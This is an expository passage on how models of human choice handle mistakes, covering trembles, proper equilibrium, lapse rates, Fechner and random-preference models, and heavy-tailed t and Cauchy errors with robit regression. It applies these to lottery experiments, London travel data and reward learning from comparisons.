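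People seem to allow for other people's mistakes, even improbable ones. In an example from *Games of Perfect Information* (1981), Player 1 can take a sure sum or leave the decision to Player 2, who chooses between nothing for both of them and an outcome that gives Player 1 a million and is also better for Player 2. People were asked how large the sure sum would have to be before they would take it. They always named a sum below a million, even when told that Player 2 was very sensible. Someone who trusted Player 2 completely would accept no less than a million. A risk-neutral person who would settle for 950,000 is acting as though Player 2 will make the wrong choice one time in 20.

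Players may also have to allow for their own mistakes. Blume and Meier (2019), in *Perfect Quasi-Perfect Equilibrium*, discuss a version of the theory in which each player expects tiny mistakes from everyone except herself. They find some of the resulting play odd, because a player may put off a decision and risk making a mistake later when she could secure the same payoff at once. The same problem arises in learning rewards from demonstrations. A driver may avoid a narrow lane only because she distrusts her own steering, but a learner that assumes she never slips will infer that she dislikes narrow lanes.

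No experiment can measure the trembles in Selten's definition, because their probability goes to zero and the definition requires only that some sequence of them supports the equilibrium. A finding that people err on 1% of easy questions therefore neither confirms nor refutes his criterion.

### Should costly mistakes be rarer?

Because the theorist may choose the trembles, strange trembles can rescue a strange equilibrium. Myerson (1978), in *Refinements of the Nash equilibrium concept*, brings the discarded equilibrium of the two-action game back to life by adding a third action that is bad for everyone. Both players receive the number shown:

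| | Other takes first | Other takes second | Other takes third |
|---|---|---|---|
| **You take first** | 1 | 0 | −9 |
| **You take second** | 0 | 0 | −7 |
| **You take third** | −9 | −7 | −7 |

Suppose the other player intends the second action but slips to the first with probability a and to the third with probability b. The expected payoff is then a − 9b from the first action and −7b from the second, so the second is better whenever b is more than half of a. The trembling-hand test allows a player to slip into a disaster as often as into a harmless alternative, so both players taking the second action is now a perfect equilibrium.

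Myerson's proper equilibrium rules this out. If one mistake would lower a player's payoff more than another, its probability must be at most a small fraction of the other's, and that fraction must shrink to zero. When both players intend the second action, slipping to the first lowers the payoff by almost nothing, and slipping to the third lowers it by 7. The slip to the third must therefore be far rarer, which makes the first action the better choice, so the equilibrium is not proper. Every proper equilibrium is perfect, but this game has a perfect equilibrium that is not proper.

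Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey went further in 1995 and gave mistakes a formula. In their quantal response equilibrium, in its usual logit form, each player follows the Boltzmann rule, with expected payoffs in place of rewards, and takes into account that the others do the same. In the game with two actions, let p be the probability that each player takes the first. The first action then pays p on average and the second pays 0, so

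p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · p))

The solution is 0.5 at β = 0, 0.66 at β = 1, 0.84 at β = 2 and 0.993 at β = 5. The players do not mostly take the second action at any β, because the first always has the higher expected payoff and Boltzmann choice never makes a worse action more likely than a better one. The absurd equilibrium therefore never arises, whereas trembling-hand perfection has to remove it afterwards. McKelvey and Palfrey also fitted the model to experimental choices, which is possible because its mistakes occur at a definite rate.

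Proper equilibrium uses only the order of the payoff losses from mistakes, while logit errors depend on the size of the losses. If one mistake loses 7.00 and another 7.01, Myerson's definition makes the second vanishingly rare compared with the first. Under logit errors with a β of 10, the second is still 90% as common as the first.

The main argument for assuming that mistakes depend on the harm they would do is that care is limited, so a player who can avoid errors by checking will check most carefully where an error would hurt most. Myerson's example gives another argument. Adding an action that no sensible player would take should not change which of the other actions are sensible, and in that game this holds only if harmless and harmful trembles have different probabilities.

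The main objection to proper equilibrium is that it assumes players take more care to avoid costlier mistakes. *Fall back proper equilibrium* (2017) argues that the players in Myerson's thought experiment are passive, which leaves unexplained why severe mistakes should be much rarer than innocuous ones, and proposes a version in which players are more active. *Extended Proper Equilibrium* makes a stronger assumption about trembles. In games with three or more players, everyone must regard a costless mistake as more likely than a costly one, even when different players would make them. This is hard to believe of real people, since a careless player could easily make costly mistakes more often than a careful player makes harmless ones.

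As with slips and lapses, the right model of trembles depends largely on whether the person notices the consequences of a mistake before acting. Myerson's rule and logit errors, which both treat more harmful mistakes as less likely, suit a chess player who sees that her queen is in danger and checks her move again, but not someone whose finger misses a button.

### Three places where chance can enter

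In a lottery experiment, subjects choose between two lotteries at a time, each a list of prizes with their probabilities, and the experimenter often pays out one of their choices to give them a reason to think. These experiments are good for counting mistakes, because in some pairs one lottery is plainly worse whatever the person's tastes. When the same pair comes up twice, subjects quite often choose differently the second time, so any theory of their behaviour needs a random part. Loomes, Moffatt and Sugden (2002), in *A microeconometric test of alternative stochastic theories of risky choice*, compare three accounts that place the randomness at different stages of the decision.

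In the random preference model, the subject has a range of tastes, some more cautious than others. She draws one at random for each choice and applies it without error. In the Fechner model, named after the nineteenth-century psychologist Gustav Fechner, her taste is fixed, but she values each lottery with a random error and picks the one she values more. With Gumbel errors this is Boltzmann choice, though economists often use Gaussian errors. In the constant-error or tremble model, she knows her taste and calculates correctly, and makes random errors only when she acts.

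Suppose a subject values a prize of x pounds at x to the power a, where a smaller a means more caution, and values a lottery at the average value of its prizes, weighted by probability. When a is about 0.757, she is indifferent between a sure £10 and a 50% chance of £25. If a varies between 0.6 and 0.9 from one choice to the next, she will sometimes take the money and sometimes the gamble, as the random preference model predicts.

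She now chooses between a 50% chance of £25 and a 45% chance of £25. The second lottery is dominated, meaning it is worse for anyone who prefers more to less. Under random preference she never chooses it, because she prefers the first lottery for every positive value of a. In the Fechner model, with a fixed at 0.757 and equal noise on every lottery, the two lotteries are worth 5.71 and 5.14. A sure £8.70 is also worth 5.14, so the model predicts that she will give up the 50% chance for the 45% chance exactly as often as for a sure £8.70. Plenty of people would take the £8.70, but hardly anyone would take the 45% chance, because that comparison requires no calculation.

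### Constant errors on their own

David Harless and Colin Camerer's 1994 method assumes that each subject has true preferences that obey the theory under test, and that she chooses against them with the same probability e on every question, easy or hard. Like Wichmann and Hill's λ, e is the probability of a wrong answer, not of a random one, which could be right by chance.

The method tests whether random errors can explain answers that contradict a theory. Suppose a theory implies that each person chooses either the safer lottery in both of two pairs or the riskier lottery in both. If the error rate e is 10%, a subject who follows the theory will choose safe then risky by mistake 9% of the time, and risky then safe equally often. If 9% of subjects showed each of these patterns, the data would be consistent with the theory. If 25% showed one and 5% the other, no single error rate could explain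 the imbalance. Harless and Camerer used this approach to compare theories of risky choice across 23 data sets.

The model's weakness is its assumption that the error rate e is the same on every question. A subject has good reason to choose consistently between a 50% and a 45% chance of the same prize, but little reason to do so between two lotteries they value almost equally. Butler, Isoni and Loomes (2012), in *Testing the ‘standard’ model of stochastic choice under risk*, conclude from earlier experiments that an error rate unrelated to the decision problem is inadequate in most circumstances.

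### Thirteen dominated choices

Loomes and colleagues analyse an experiment in which 92 students, in two samples of 46, each faced 45 pairs of lotteries twice. Five of the pairs contained a dominated lottery, and students picked it in 13 of 920 choices (1.4%). In the other 40 pairs, where tastes could reasonably differ, a student's second choice contradicted the first in 18.3% of cases.

The constant-error model cannot fit both the 18.3% rate at which students contradicted themselves and the 1.4% rate at which they chose dominated options. If every student had a true preference in each pair and answered wrongly with probability e, she would contradict herself with probability 2e(1 − e) when asked the same question twice. An e of 10.2% gives the observed 18.3%, but implies about 94 dominated choices, seven times the actual number. An e of 1.4% fits the dominated choices but predicts contradictions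 in only 2.8% of cases.

The Fechner model explains the contradictions better, because it allows frequent errors in close pairs and few in others. However, it also allows frequent errors when a dominated lottery is only slightly worse. According to Butler and colleagues, studies including this one have shown that the basic Fechner model predicts many more choices of dominated lotteries than experimenters usually observe. Random preference explains why people who change their minds about risk rarely choose a dominated lottery, but it predicts that they never will, and the students did so 13 times.

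Loomes and colleagues therefore fitted combinations of the three with two theories of how people value a lottery. Expected utility theory weights the value of each prize by its probability. Rank-dependent theory replaces the probabilities with weights that depend on how a prize ranks among the possible results, so a person can, for example, give extra weight to a small chance of the best prize. Under both theories, people never make dominated choices. The statistical framework let students differ, so a student who always played safe did not have to be treated as a noisy version of one who liked to gamble.

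The best-fitting model combined random preference with a tremble, and used rank-dependent theory for the values. In this model, shifting tastes account for most of the contradictory choices, and trembles account for the dominated ones. If half of all trembles land on the dominated lottery, 13 dominated choices in 920 imply that the students trembled on about 2.8% of questions. Treating these choices as independent gives a 95% range of roughly 1.5% to 4.8% for that rate, and the true range is wider if two or three careless students made most of them. Thirteen cases are too few to show whether the students trembled less when a dominated lottery was much worse than when it was slightly worse.

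Trembles became less frequent as the students gained experience, so 2.8% is an average over a falling rate. Applying it to the whole session would give too much weight to odd choices near the beginning and too little to those near the end. The students' choices also moved closer to expected utility theory, which suggests that some of their apparent distortion of probabilities came from unfamiliarity with the task. Butler and colleagues remark that many behaviours that experimenters once counted as violations of expected utility are compatible with it under some assumptions about noise but not others. The noise model thus affects conclusions about both what people value and how large their errors are.

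### What one dominated choice does to a fit

Under pure random preference, a dominated choice has a probability of zero. The probability of a whole data set is the product of the probabilities of its choices, so one dominated choice makes it zero. The 92 students made 8,280 choices, and a single misclick in a dominance question would have refuted the model however well it fitted the other 8,279. Changing the distribution of tastes doesn't help, because the dominated option is worse under every taste. A tremble rate of 2.8% fixes the problem by raising the probability of the dominated choice to 1.4%, which gives a log loss of 4.3, and it barely changes the model's fit to the other choices.

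The Fechner model gives a dominated choice a positive probability, but such a choice can still distort the model's estimates. For example, if the subject with a at 0.757 picks the less valuable option 30% of the time in pairs like the one with the sure £8.70, the Gaussian version of the model gives her a probability of about one in 850,000 of choosing a 45% chance of £25 over a 90% chance of £25. If she makes that choice by pressing the wrong key, the estimated noise has to rise for every comparison, as it did after the rater's misclick on an easy pair. If the analyst also estimates a, the slip can distort her apparent attitude to risk.

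Dominance questions with a narrow gap lower the noise estimate instead. Subjects almost never choose the slightly worse lottery, so the model needs little noise to fit these choices, but it needs more to fit their contradictory choices in other pairs. The fitted value falls between the two and describes neither kind of question. Butler and colleagues warn that an inadequate noise model may lead to serious errors in the estimated parameters and wrong inferences about people's preferences. They note that the Fechner model is still popular, perhaps because it is easy to estimate.

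### Noise that depends on the comparison

Adding a tremble to the Fechner model fixes its tail, but Butler and colleagues found a fault that a tremble cannot fix. The basic model gives each lottery a separate error, whose size depends only on that lottery. They tested this with 138 students at the University of East Anglia. The "$-bet" gave a 25% chance of £40. The "P-bet" gave a 90% chance of £10 to some students and a 65% chance of £10 to the rest. The students chose between each bet and four sure sums from £4 to £10, and between each bet and four long shots that paid £60 with a probability of 10% to 25%. Each student faced every choice at least three times and made 52 decisions in total, one of which the experimenters paid out.

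As the alternative improves, fewer people choose the bet. The decline is more gradual when the comparison is noisier, because noise leads some people to abandon the bet while it is still the better option and others to keep choosing it after it has become the worse one. The alternatives are the same for both bets, so any difference in steepness must come from the bets themselves. If the $-bet is noisier than the P-bet against sure sums, it must also be noisier against long shots.

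The experiment contradicted this. The P-bet appeared less noisy than the $-bet when compared with sure sums, and noisier when compared with long shots. Random preference explains the reversal. A P-bet is much like a sure sum, so people with very different attitudes to risk value it at similar amounts of money but differ widely over how it compares with a long shot. The $-bet is more like a long shot, so they differ more over its value in money and less over how it compares with a long shot. Pavlo Blavatskyy's version of the Fechner model, in which the noise depends on the pair of options, also fits the data, but a similar proposal by Nathaniel Wilcox does not.

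Boltzmann choice with a single beta makes an even stronger assumption than the model that failed here, because it gives every option an error of the same size. Adding a lapse rate would account for occasional slips but would not make similar options easier to compare than dissimilar ones.

### How to test for a tremble

Adding a tremble to a model never worsens its fit, so a test is needed to tell whether the data support it. *Testing for the presence of a tremble in economic experiments* (Moffatt and Peters, 2001) uses the classical trinity of statistical tests. The likelihood-ratio test fits the model with and without a tremble and compares how probable the data are under each. The Wald test fits only the model with a tremble and measures how many standard errors the estimated tremble rate is from zero. The Lagrange multiplier test fits only the model without one and checks whether the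 data would become more probable if the tremble rate rose slightly above zero.

The last of these shows which choices count as evidence. If the model without a tremble gives an observed choice between two options a probability of P, then raising the tremble rate slightly from zero changes the log-likelihood of that choice at a rate of

1 / (2P) − 1

A choice with a P of 0.5 contributes nothing. A confident, correct prediction lowers the total by at most 0.5, since random answering would make that choice less likely. Under Boltzmann choice, a wrong answer adds 3.2 at a value gap of 2 and about 11,000 at a gap of 10, which would take at least 22,000 correct predictions to offset. The test sums these contributions over all the choices and compares the total with its expected spread if nobody trembled.

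The probabilities P come from a fitted model, and fitting has already raised the model's noise to make the slips less improbable, so the evidence for a tremble looks weaker than it would under the true parameters. The total also consists of many small negative terms and a few huge positive ones, so the usual normal approximation can be poor unless there are a great many choices. An analyst can instead simulate data sets without trembles and count how often the total is at least as large as the observed one.

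The likelihood-ratio test needs an adjustment as well, because a tremble rate cannot be negative. If nobody trembles, the best-fitting rate will be exactly zero in about half of all large data sets. The critical value at the 5% level is therefore about 2.7, instead of the 3.8 in standard tables. An analyst who uses 3.8 will miss some genuine trembles.

Most lottery experiments ask each subject many questions, and answers by the same person tend to resemble each other. Moffatt (2020), in *Experimetrics*, points out that this dependence invalidates any test that treats all observations as independent. It also matters for trembles because, in a model that gives everyone the same taste, the choices of a few unusually cautious subjects can look like mistakes. Some of the fitted tremble rate would then reflect differences in taste. Moffatt and Peters extend their method to panel data of this kind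 and apply it to data from a well-known experiment.

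## Heavy-tailed error distributions

Lapse rates and trembles keep the ordinary choice rule and add a second process to it. A third way to allow for large errors is to change the noise within the rule, replacing the errors of Boltzmann choice with errors from a distribution that occasionally produces very large values. One formula then covers both wavering between close options and picking a terrible one.

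### Random utility

Economists' random utility models, like the Fechner model, add a random term to each option's reward and assume that the person chooses the option with the highest total. Krueger, Bierlaire and colleagues (2021), in *Robust discrete choice models with t-distributed kernel errors*, call random utility by far the most widely adopted basis for models of choice. The random term can represent a passing whim, a misperception, or any other influence on the choice that the analyst has not recorded.

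The random terms affect the choice only through their difference. If the safe answer about cleaning a bathroom is better than the dangerous one by 10, a person picks the dangerous one only when its random term exceeds the other by more than 10. Let F(x) be the probability that the difference between the two terms is smaller than x. The error rate at a given value gap is then 1 − F(gap), so choosing a noise model for comparisons means choosing F. Gumbel terms make F the sigmoid and give Boltzmann choice, and Gaussian terms give probit.

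If the noise terms follow an exponential distribution, their difference follows a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and two exponential tails. Mikkola, Acerbi and Klami (2025), in *Score-Based Density Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, use both Gumbel and exponential noise to infer an expert's beliefs from her comparisons, and they describe the Laplace curve as heavier-tailed. At equal spread its tail is heavier than the Boltzmann curve's, but it still shrinks exponentially. A Laplace curve as steep at zero as the Boltzmann curve gives an error rate of ½ · exp(−gap/2), which is 0.34% at a gap of 10 and 0.0023% at a gap of 20. It therefore makes large errors more likely than Boltzmann choice does, without having a heavy tail in the strict sense. Mikkola and colleagues also point out that the learner can recover the expert's beliefs exactly only if it has the right noise family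 and scale.

### Degrees of freedom

The usual source of heavy tails is Student's t-distribution, a symmetric bell curve with one extra parameter, the degrees of freedom ν (nu). With unit scale its density is

f(x) = C · (1 + x²/ν)^(−(ν+1)/2)

where C is the constant that makes the total probability 1. Far from the centre, the probability of an error larger than x shrinks like 1/x^ν. Doubling a large gap therefore halves the error rate when ν is 1, divides it by 4 when ν is 2 and divides it by 128 when ν is 7. Under Boltzmann choice, going from a gap of 10 to a gap of 20 divides it by about 22,000.

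The t-distribution with one degree of freedom is the Cauchy distribution, and it approaches the Gaussian as the degrees of freedom, ν, increase. Dubey, Bansal and colleagues (2020) say in *A Generalized Continuous-Multinomial Response Model with a t-distributed Error Kernel* that it resembles the Gaussian above 30 degrees of freedom and the logistic curve of Boltzmann choice at about 7. *A new class of flexible link functions with application to species co-occurrence* (2014) notes that the t-distribution with 9 degrees of freedom has the same kurtosis as the logistic distribution. Kurtosis measures how much of a distribution's spread comes from extreme values.

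To compare the curves fairly, the table gives each t-distribution the scale at which it is as steep at zero as the Boltzmann curve. For the Cauchy the error rate is then

error = 1/2 − arctan(π · gap / 4) / π

and for two degrees of freedom it is 1/2 − gap / (2 · √(gap² + 4)). The last column adds a 2% lapse rate to the Boltzmann formula.

| Value gap | Boltzmann | t, ν = 7 | t, ν = 2 | Cauchy (ν = 1) | Boltzmann with 2% lapses |
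|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 12% | 12% | 15% | 18% | 13% |
| 5 | 0.67% | 0.71% | 3.6% | 7.9% | 1.7% |
| 10 | 0.0045% | 0.017% | 0.97% | 4.0% | 1.0% |
| 20 | 0.0000002% | 0.0002% | 0.25% | 2.0% | 1.0% |

A t distribution with seven degrees of freedom reproduces Boltzmann choice almost perfectly up to a gap of 5. At a gap of 20 it makes an error about 900 times as likely as Boltzmann choice does, but the probability is still only 2 in a million. The Cauchy curve departs much more from Boltzmann choice. At large gaps its error rate is close to 0.4 divided by the gap, so it stays above the lapse model's 1% floor until a gap of about 40. It also predicts more errors at moderate gaps, because a single parameter shapes both the middle of the curve and the tail.

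### Rarer, but only slowly

If errors are heavy-tailed, people's error rate keeps falling slowly as the gap in value between the options widens, whereas with an error floor it eventually levels off above zero.

The two claims are easier to compare through another description of the t-distribution, which Krueger and colleagues use to fit their models. Each choice has its own noise level, and its error is drawn from a Gaussian with that amount of noise. If the noise level varies from choice to choice in a particular way, the errors as a whole follow a t-distribution, and the degrees of freedom, ν, control how much the level varies. The noise is more than ten times its base level in about 8% of choices when ν = 1, in about 1% when ν = 2, and in fewer than one in a million when ν = 7.

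A lapse can be described the same way, as a trial with infinite noise, where the difference in reward has no effect and the choice is a coin toss. A 2% lapse rate then means that the noise is infinite on 2% of trials. Under a t-distribution the noise is sometimes very large but always finite, so a large enough difference in reward always outweighs it.

Heavy-tailed errors suit a rater whose concentration or understanding of the question varies, so that she sometimes judges badly but would still notice a large enough difference. A minimum error rate suits slips and lapses. Raters probably make both kinds of error, and an analyst can add a lapse rate to a t-distribution, but estimating both takes a lot of data.

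### What a wrong answer does to the fit

Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, gives the general formulas for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without first fitting a separate reward model. For any error distribution F with density f, the log loss of a choice is −log F, and its pull (the size of the loss gradient) is f/F, apart from a factor of beta. For a wrong answer, the pull is therefore the density divided by the error rate, both taken at the gap. Kruzhilov notes that the Gaussian pull keeps growing as a pair becomes more badly misranked, unlike the logistic pull.

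With a t-distribution, the pull shrinks as the gap widens and is close to ν divided by the gap when the gap is large. The Gaussian in the next table has the same spread as the Boltzmann noise.

| Value gap | Pull, Gaussian | Pull, Boltzmann | Pull, t with ν = 2 | Pull, Cauchy | Pull, Boltzmann with 2% lapses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.81 |
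| 5 | 1.7 | 0.99 | 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 3.1 | 1.00 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.004 |
| 20 | 6.1 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.0000002 |

The Cauchy model starts to discount wrong answers at smaller gaps than the lapse model does, but its log loss for a wrong answer grows without limit as the gap widens, whereas the lapse model caps the loss at 4.6. The Cauchy loss is 2.5 at a gap of 5, 3.2 at 10 and 3.9 at 20, and each further doubling adds 0.69.

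The rater answered 17 of 20 pairs one point apart correctly, and Boltzmann choice, the lapse model and the Cauchy model can all reproduce that 85% accuracy. After she misclicks on an easy pair, the Boltzmann fit predicts 52% accuracy on the close pairs, the Cauchy fit predicts 80%, and the better fit of the lapse model still predicts 85%. The Cauchy likelihood has only one peak in this example, so a search that climbs from zero finds it. With other data it could have several, as the lapse likelihood does here.

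A learner using the Cauchy model also updates more slowly after repeated surprising choices. If the learner is again 99.9% sure that A is better than B by 10, one choice of B multiplies the odds that B is better by 24. The learner is then 2.3% sure that B is better, compared with 9% under the lapse model. After a second choice of B, these probabilities rise to 36% and 91%. The Cauchy model has a 4% error rate at this gap, so two errors in a row are less improbable than under the lapse model. At a gap of 20, the Cauchy factor doubles to 48, while the lapse factor stays at 99.

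### Telling a heavy tail from a floor

If the analyst knew the true value gaps, she could distinguish Cauchy errors from a constant error floor by counting errors at several large gaps. The Cauchy error rate halves when the gap doubles from 10 to 20, and again from 20 to 40, while the floor stays the same. Distinguishing an error rate of 1% from one of 2% with a likelihood ratio of 20 to 1 takes about 1,000 answers.

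An analyst usually doesn't know the utility gaps between options and has to estimate them from the same choices, so asking about one pair repeatedly doesn't show which error model is right. Suppose a rater picks A over B 99% of the time. The gap is 4.6 under Boltzmann choice, about 40 under the Cauchy model, and infinite under a model with a 2% lapse rate, and each model fits that pair perfectly.

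Chains of comparisons can separate the models, because rewards add up along a chain. Suppose several answers form a ladder with equal steps, and raters prefer each answer to the one just below it 85% of the time. Each model then predicts how often they will go wrong on answers further apart:

| Steps apart | Boltzmann | Boltzmann with 2% lapses | Cauchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 15% | 15% |
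| 2 | 3.0% | 3.6% | 7.9% |
| 5 | 0.017% | 1.0% | 3.2% |
| 10 | 0.000003% | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| 20 | practically 0 | 1.0% | 0.8% |

About 200 answers on pairs two steps apart on the ladder are enough to separate the Cauchy model from the lapse model at a ratio of 20 to 1. A t-distribution with more degrees of freedom is harder to distinguish from the lapse model, and doing so takes thousands of answers on pairs that are far apart. Reward-learning data sets seldom contain many such pairs, because developers prefer to ask about responses that are close in quality.

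The test assumes equal noise for every pair, which the lottery experiment by Butler and colleagues gave reason to doubt. If distant answers are also less alike, and unlike answers are harder to compare, the error rate at five or ten steps could stay high under any of the three models. Using pairs that differ in only one obvious respect would reduce this problem.

### Robit regression

Kenneth Lange, Roderick Little and Jeremy Taylor advocated the t-distribution in 1989 to make ordinary regression less sensitive to outliers. Chuanhai Liu applied the idea to yes-or-no data in 2004 and called the method robit regression. It keeps the structure of probit but replaces the Gaussian with a t-distribution, whose degrees of freedom the analyst can fix in advance or estimate. According to *Regression models for binary data with scale mixtures of centered skew-normal link* (2024), Liu proposed robit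 because probit and logistic estimates are not robust, and robit can approximate both models.

A robit model is robust because it gives less weight to choices with large errors. If each choice's noise level were known, fitting the model would reduce to an ordinary weighted regression in which noisier choices count for less. The noise levels are unknown, but a large error is evidence of high noise. With ν degrees of freedom, a choice with an error of z, measured in units of the base noise, has an average weight of (ν + 1) / (ν + z²). When ν is 2, an error of 1 has a weight of 1 and an error of 10 has a weight of 0.03. *Parameter Expansion and Efficient Inference* (2011) fits the model with expectation–maximisation (EM), an algorithm that alternates between filling in the missing quantities and running the regression. The paper treats ν as known and recommends a value of about 7 for a robust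 approximation to logistic regression.

Seven degrees of freedom give only mild protection, since the error rates in the first table imply that a wrong answer at a gap of 10 is still a one-in-6,000 event. *Estimation and prediction for spatial generalized linear mixed models with parametric links* (2018) recommends low degrees of freedom for data with outlying observations. *Fully Bayesian Classification with Heavy-tailed Priors for Selection in High-dimensional Features* (2016) scales its t-distribution to resemble the logistic near zero and differ only in the tails, much as the tables here do. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Sparse Softmax Regression* (2026) presents robit as more robust than logit and probit when some labels have been flipped, and a misclick flips a comparison in the same way.

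The extreme member of the family, with one degree of freedom, is called the cauchit or Cauchy link in regression software. It is easy to compute because its choice probabilities need only an arctangent.

### A Gaussian model fitted to heavy-tailed choices

Robit models spread slowly from yes-or-no answers to choices among several options. Dubey and colleagues published what they describe as the first such model in 2020, and Krueger and colleagues followed with a more flexible version. They list three sources of outliers in choice data: behaviour the analyst's model does not account for, people who report the wrong option, and records that misclassify the choice, as when a phone app records one mode of transport as another. An outlier among choices is an answer to which a non-robust model gives a low probability, rather than an extreme value as it would be among measurements.

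Their first simulation shows what happens when an analyst assumes Gaussian errors but the true errors have heavy tails. They generated 10,000 choices among four options, using t-distributed errors with two degrees of freedom (ν), and fitted three models. The multinomial probit has Gaussian errors. The multinomial robit has t-distributed errors with a single ν. The generalised robit has a separate ν for each option's difference from a reference option.

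The sum of squared differences between each model's choice probabilities and the true ones was 70.1 for the probit, 2.2 for the robit and 4.2 for the generalised robit. Over the 40,000 probabilities, this gives a typical error of about 4 percentage points for the probit and less than 1 for the robit. The robit also recovered the true ν within its margin of uncertainty.

The errors were smaller in the elasticities that planners use. An elasticity is the percentage change in how often people choose an option when one of its attributes rises by 1%. Where the models differed most, the true elasticities were 1.68 and 1.67. The probit estimated 1.60 and 1.56, and the robit 1.70 and 1.65. In these cases, the worst the paper reports, the Gaussian assumption understated people's responsiveness by 5 to 7% but did not change any signs or rankings.

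In a second simulation the three differences had 5, 3 and 1 degrees of freedom. The probit scored 79.4, the ordinary robit 16.0 and the generalised robit 2.5. For the option with the heaviest tail, the probit estimated one elasticity at 1.08 when its true value was 1.25. For another attribute of the same option, the true elasticity was −0.65, and the ordinary robit's estimate of −0.70 was no better than the probit's. Assuming the same tail for all the differences can therefore leave some of the distortion.

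Both simulations draw their data from one of the robit models, so they show that the method works when its assumptions hold. Neither includes choices with a constant lapse rate, so they don't test whether a robit fit also works when there is an error floor.

### Trips across London

Krueger and colleagues fitted their models to real choices from the London Travel Demand Survey of 2012 to 2015. They used 9,658 trips by 4,000 people, who walked, cycled, took public transport or drove, and tested the models on one trip each by another 1,000 people. The models included cost, travel time, transfers, the variability of traffic and some facts about the traveller. They conjecture that a household survey of this kind contains some mistaken records, but nobody knows which ones.

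| | Probit | Robit | Generalised robit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood, 9,658 training trips | −8295.6 | −8099.7 | −8090.0 |
| Log-likelihood, 1,000 test trips | −962.0 | −955.6 | −954.3 |
| Value of an hour saved outside a vehicle | £32.70 | £37.03 | £36.17 |
| Value of an hour saved inside a vehicle | £19.26 | £22.14 | £21.54 |
| Change in walking per 1% change in walking time | −1.57% | −1.77% | −1.78% |

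One additional parameter raised the log-likelihood of the training trips by 196 points, a very large gain. On 1,000 test trips by new people, the gain was 6.4 points, about a third as much per trip. Krueger and colleagues call the improvement considerable in both cases. That seems too strong for the test trips, since the average probability the model gave to the mode people actually used rose by less than 1%.

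The estimated degrees of freedom, ν, were 2.23 (95% interval 1.77 to 2.72), so the error distribution was far from both the Gaussian and the logistic. The generalised model estimated ν separately for each mode compared with driving, and found 18.5 for public transport, 4.7 for walking and 1.2 for cycling. The tail was heaviest for cycling, the rarest mode, which accounted for only 3.5% of trips.

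The model has no data on who owns a bicycle or enjoys riding one, so a keen cyclist looks like someone who keeps making an improbable choice. The 1.2 therefore does not measure how often Londoners cycle by accident. Krueger and colleagues themselves count choices as aberrant when the analyst knows little about what influences them. In line with this, the gain from heavy tails on the training trips fell from 196 to 117 log points once the models let people differ in how much they minded travel time and traffic, although these richer models predicted the test trips worse than the simple ones did.

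Most of the substantive conclusions held under the heavier-tailed errors. Estimated willingness to pay for shorter travel time was higher under the robit models, but the uncertainty intervals overlap heavily and the paper reports no significant difference. Willingness to pay to avoid transfers and unreliable traffic hardly changed. Walking appeared more responsive to walking time, which would strengthen the case for moving walkways. Cycling appeared less responsive to cycling time, with an elasticity of −0.97 under the probit, −0.68 under the robit and −0.86 under the generalised robit. Women were significantly more inclined than men to drive rather than walk under the probit, but not under either robit model.

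Dubey and colleagues found somewhat larger differences in a study of electric vehicles, where assuming heavy-tailed noise lowered the estimated elasticities and raised the estimates of what people would pay for better vehicles. Both studies compare t-distributed errors with Gaussian ones, which have the thinnest tails in common use. An ordinary logit would probably achieve some of the same gain, as would a probit with a small lapse rate, which neither study tried. The London data are good evidence against Gaussian noise but weak evidence for a heavy tail over a lapse rate.

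### How far to trust the tail

Degrees of freedom are hard to estimate, because the choices that reveal them are rare. To tell seven degrees of freedom from Boltzmann choice at a ratio of 20 to 1, an analyst would need about 31,000 answers at a known gap of 10. In the London study, the interval for public transport ran from 9 to 41 even with nearly 10,000 trips. However, Krueger and colleagues' method recovered the true values in both simulations, and the interval for the single ν was fairly narrow. An imprecise estimate does little harm when ν is large, since the curves then differ only at gaps where errors hardly ever occur. An analyst with little data can fix ν at a low value, as vision scientists sometimes fix the lapse rate.

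Very low degrees of freedom also cause problems. Dubey and colleagues illustrate the merits of heavy tails with commuters who rarely cycle. For a well-paid commuter who is not a student, the probit gives a 1% chance of cycling, and a robit with 0.1 degrees of freedom gives 38%. They count this as an improvement because a good model should assign a high probability to rare choices that occur. But the robit also gives a 38% chance of cycling to every similar commuter who drives. With 0.1 degrees of freedom, a large gap in reward has to grow about a thousandfold to halve the error rate, so the model hardly uses rewards to predict choices.

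Computation is a serious problem when there are more than two options, because the choice probabilities then have no closed form. Dubey and colleagues approximate them by simulation, and their fits failed to converge when they left the correlations between errors unrestricted. Krueger and colleagues criticise that method as slow, and also criticise Jean Peyhardi's method, which refits the whole model at many values of ν. They replace both with Gibbs sampling, which draws the unknown quantities in turn, each given the current values of the others. It avoids the difficult integrals but needed 100,000 rounds per model. This problem largely disappears with two options, because F is then an ordinary one-dimensional function, so a reward learner that uses comparisons can replace the sigmoid with a t curve with little extra computation.

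Kruzhilov objects specifically to Cauchy noise, which has no mean because extreme values keep dominating the average however many draws one collects. He concedes that the choice probability is still well defined, but argues that it no longer makes sense to speak of a reward plus noise of a certain scale when the expected size of the noise is infinite. He therefore restricts his analysis to noise with a finite mean, which includes the Laplace distribution and t-distributions with more than one degree of freedom.

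The Cauchy's missing mean matters little for fitting a reward, since the likelihood uses only F. A t-distribution with 1.01 degrees of freedom has a finite mean and predicts almost the same choices as the Cauchy at any reward gap a data set is likely to contain. The missing mean matters more to economists who want to calculate how much an extra option benefits people, because that calculation averages the random terms themselves.

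Heavy-tailed errors cause a less familiar problem when there are many options. Suppose one of 1,000 options is better than all the others by 10. Boltzmann choice picks it 96% of the time. If each option has its own independent Cauchy error, scaled as in the tables, at least one of the 999 worse options almost always has an enormous error, and the best option is chosen only about one time in 1,000, barely more often than by chance. The problem is much less severe in the model of Krueger and colleagues, because all the options in a choice share one noise level. With a shared level and one degree of freedom, the best option is chosen about three times in four. For demonstrations, where there may be millions of options, the assumption of a shared noise level matters more than the exact value of ν.

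## Whether lapses are constant, independent and random

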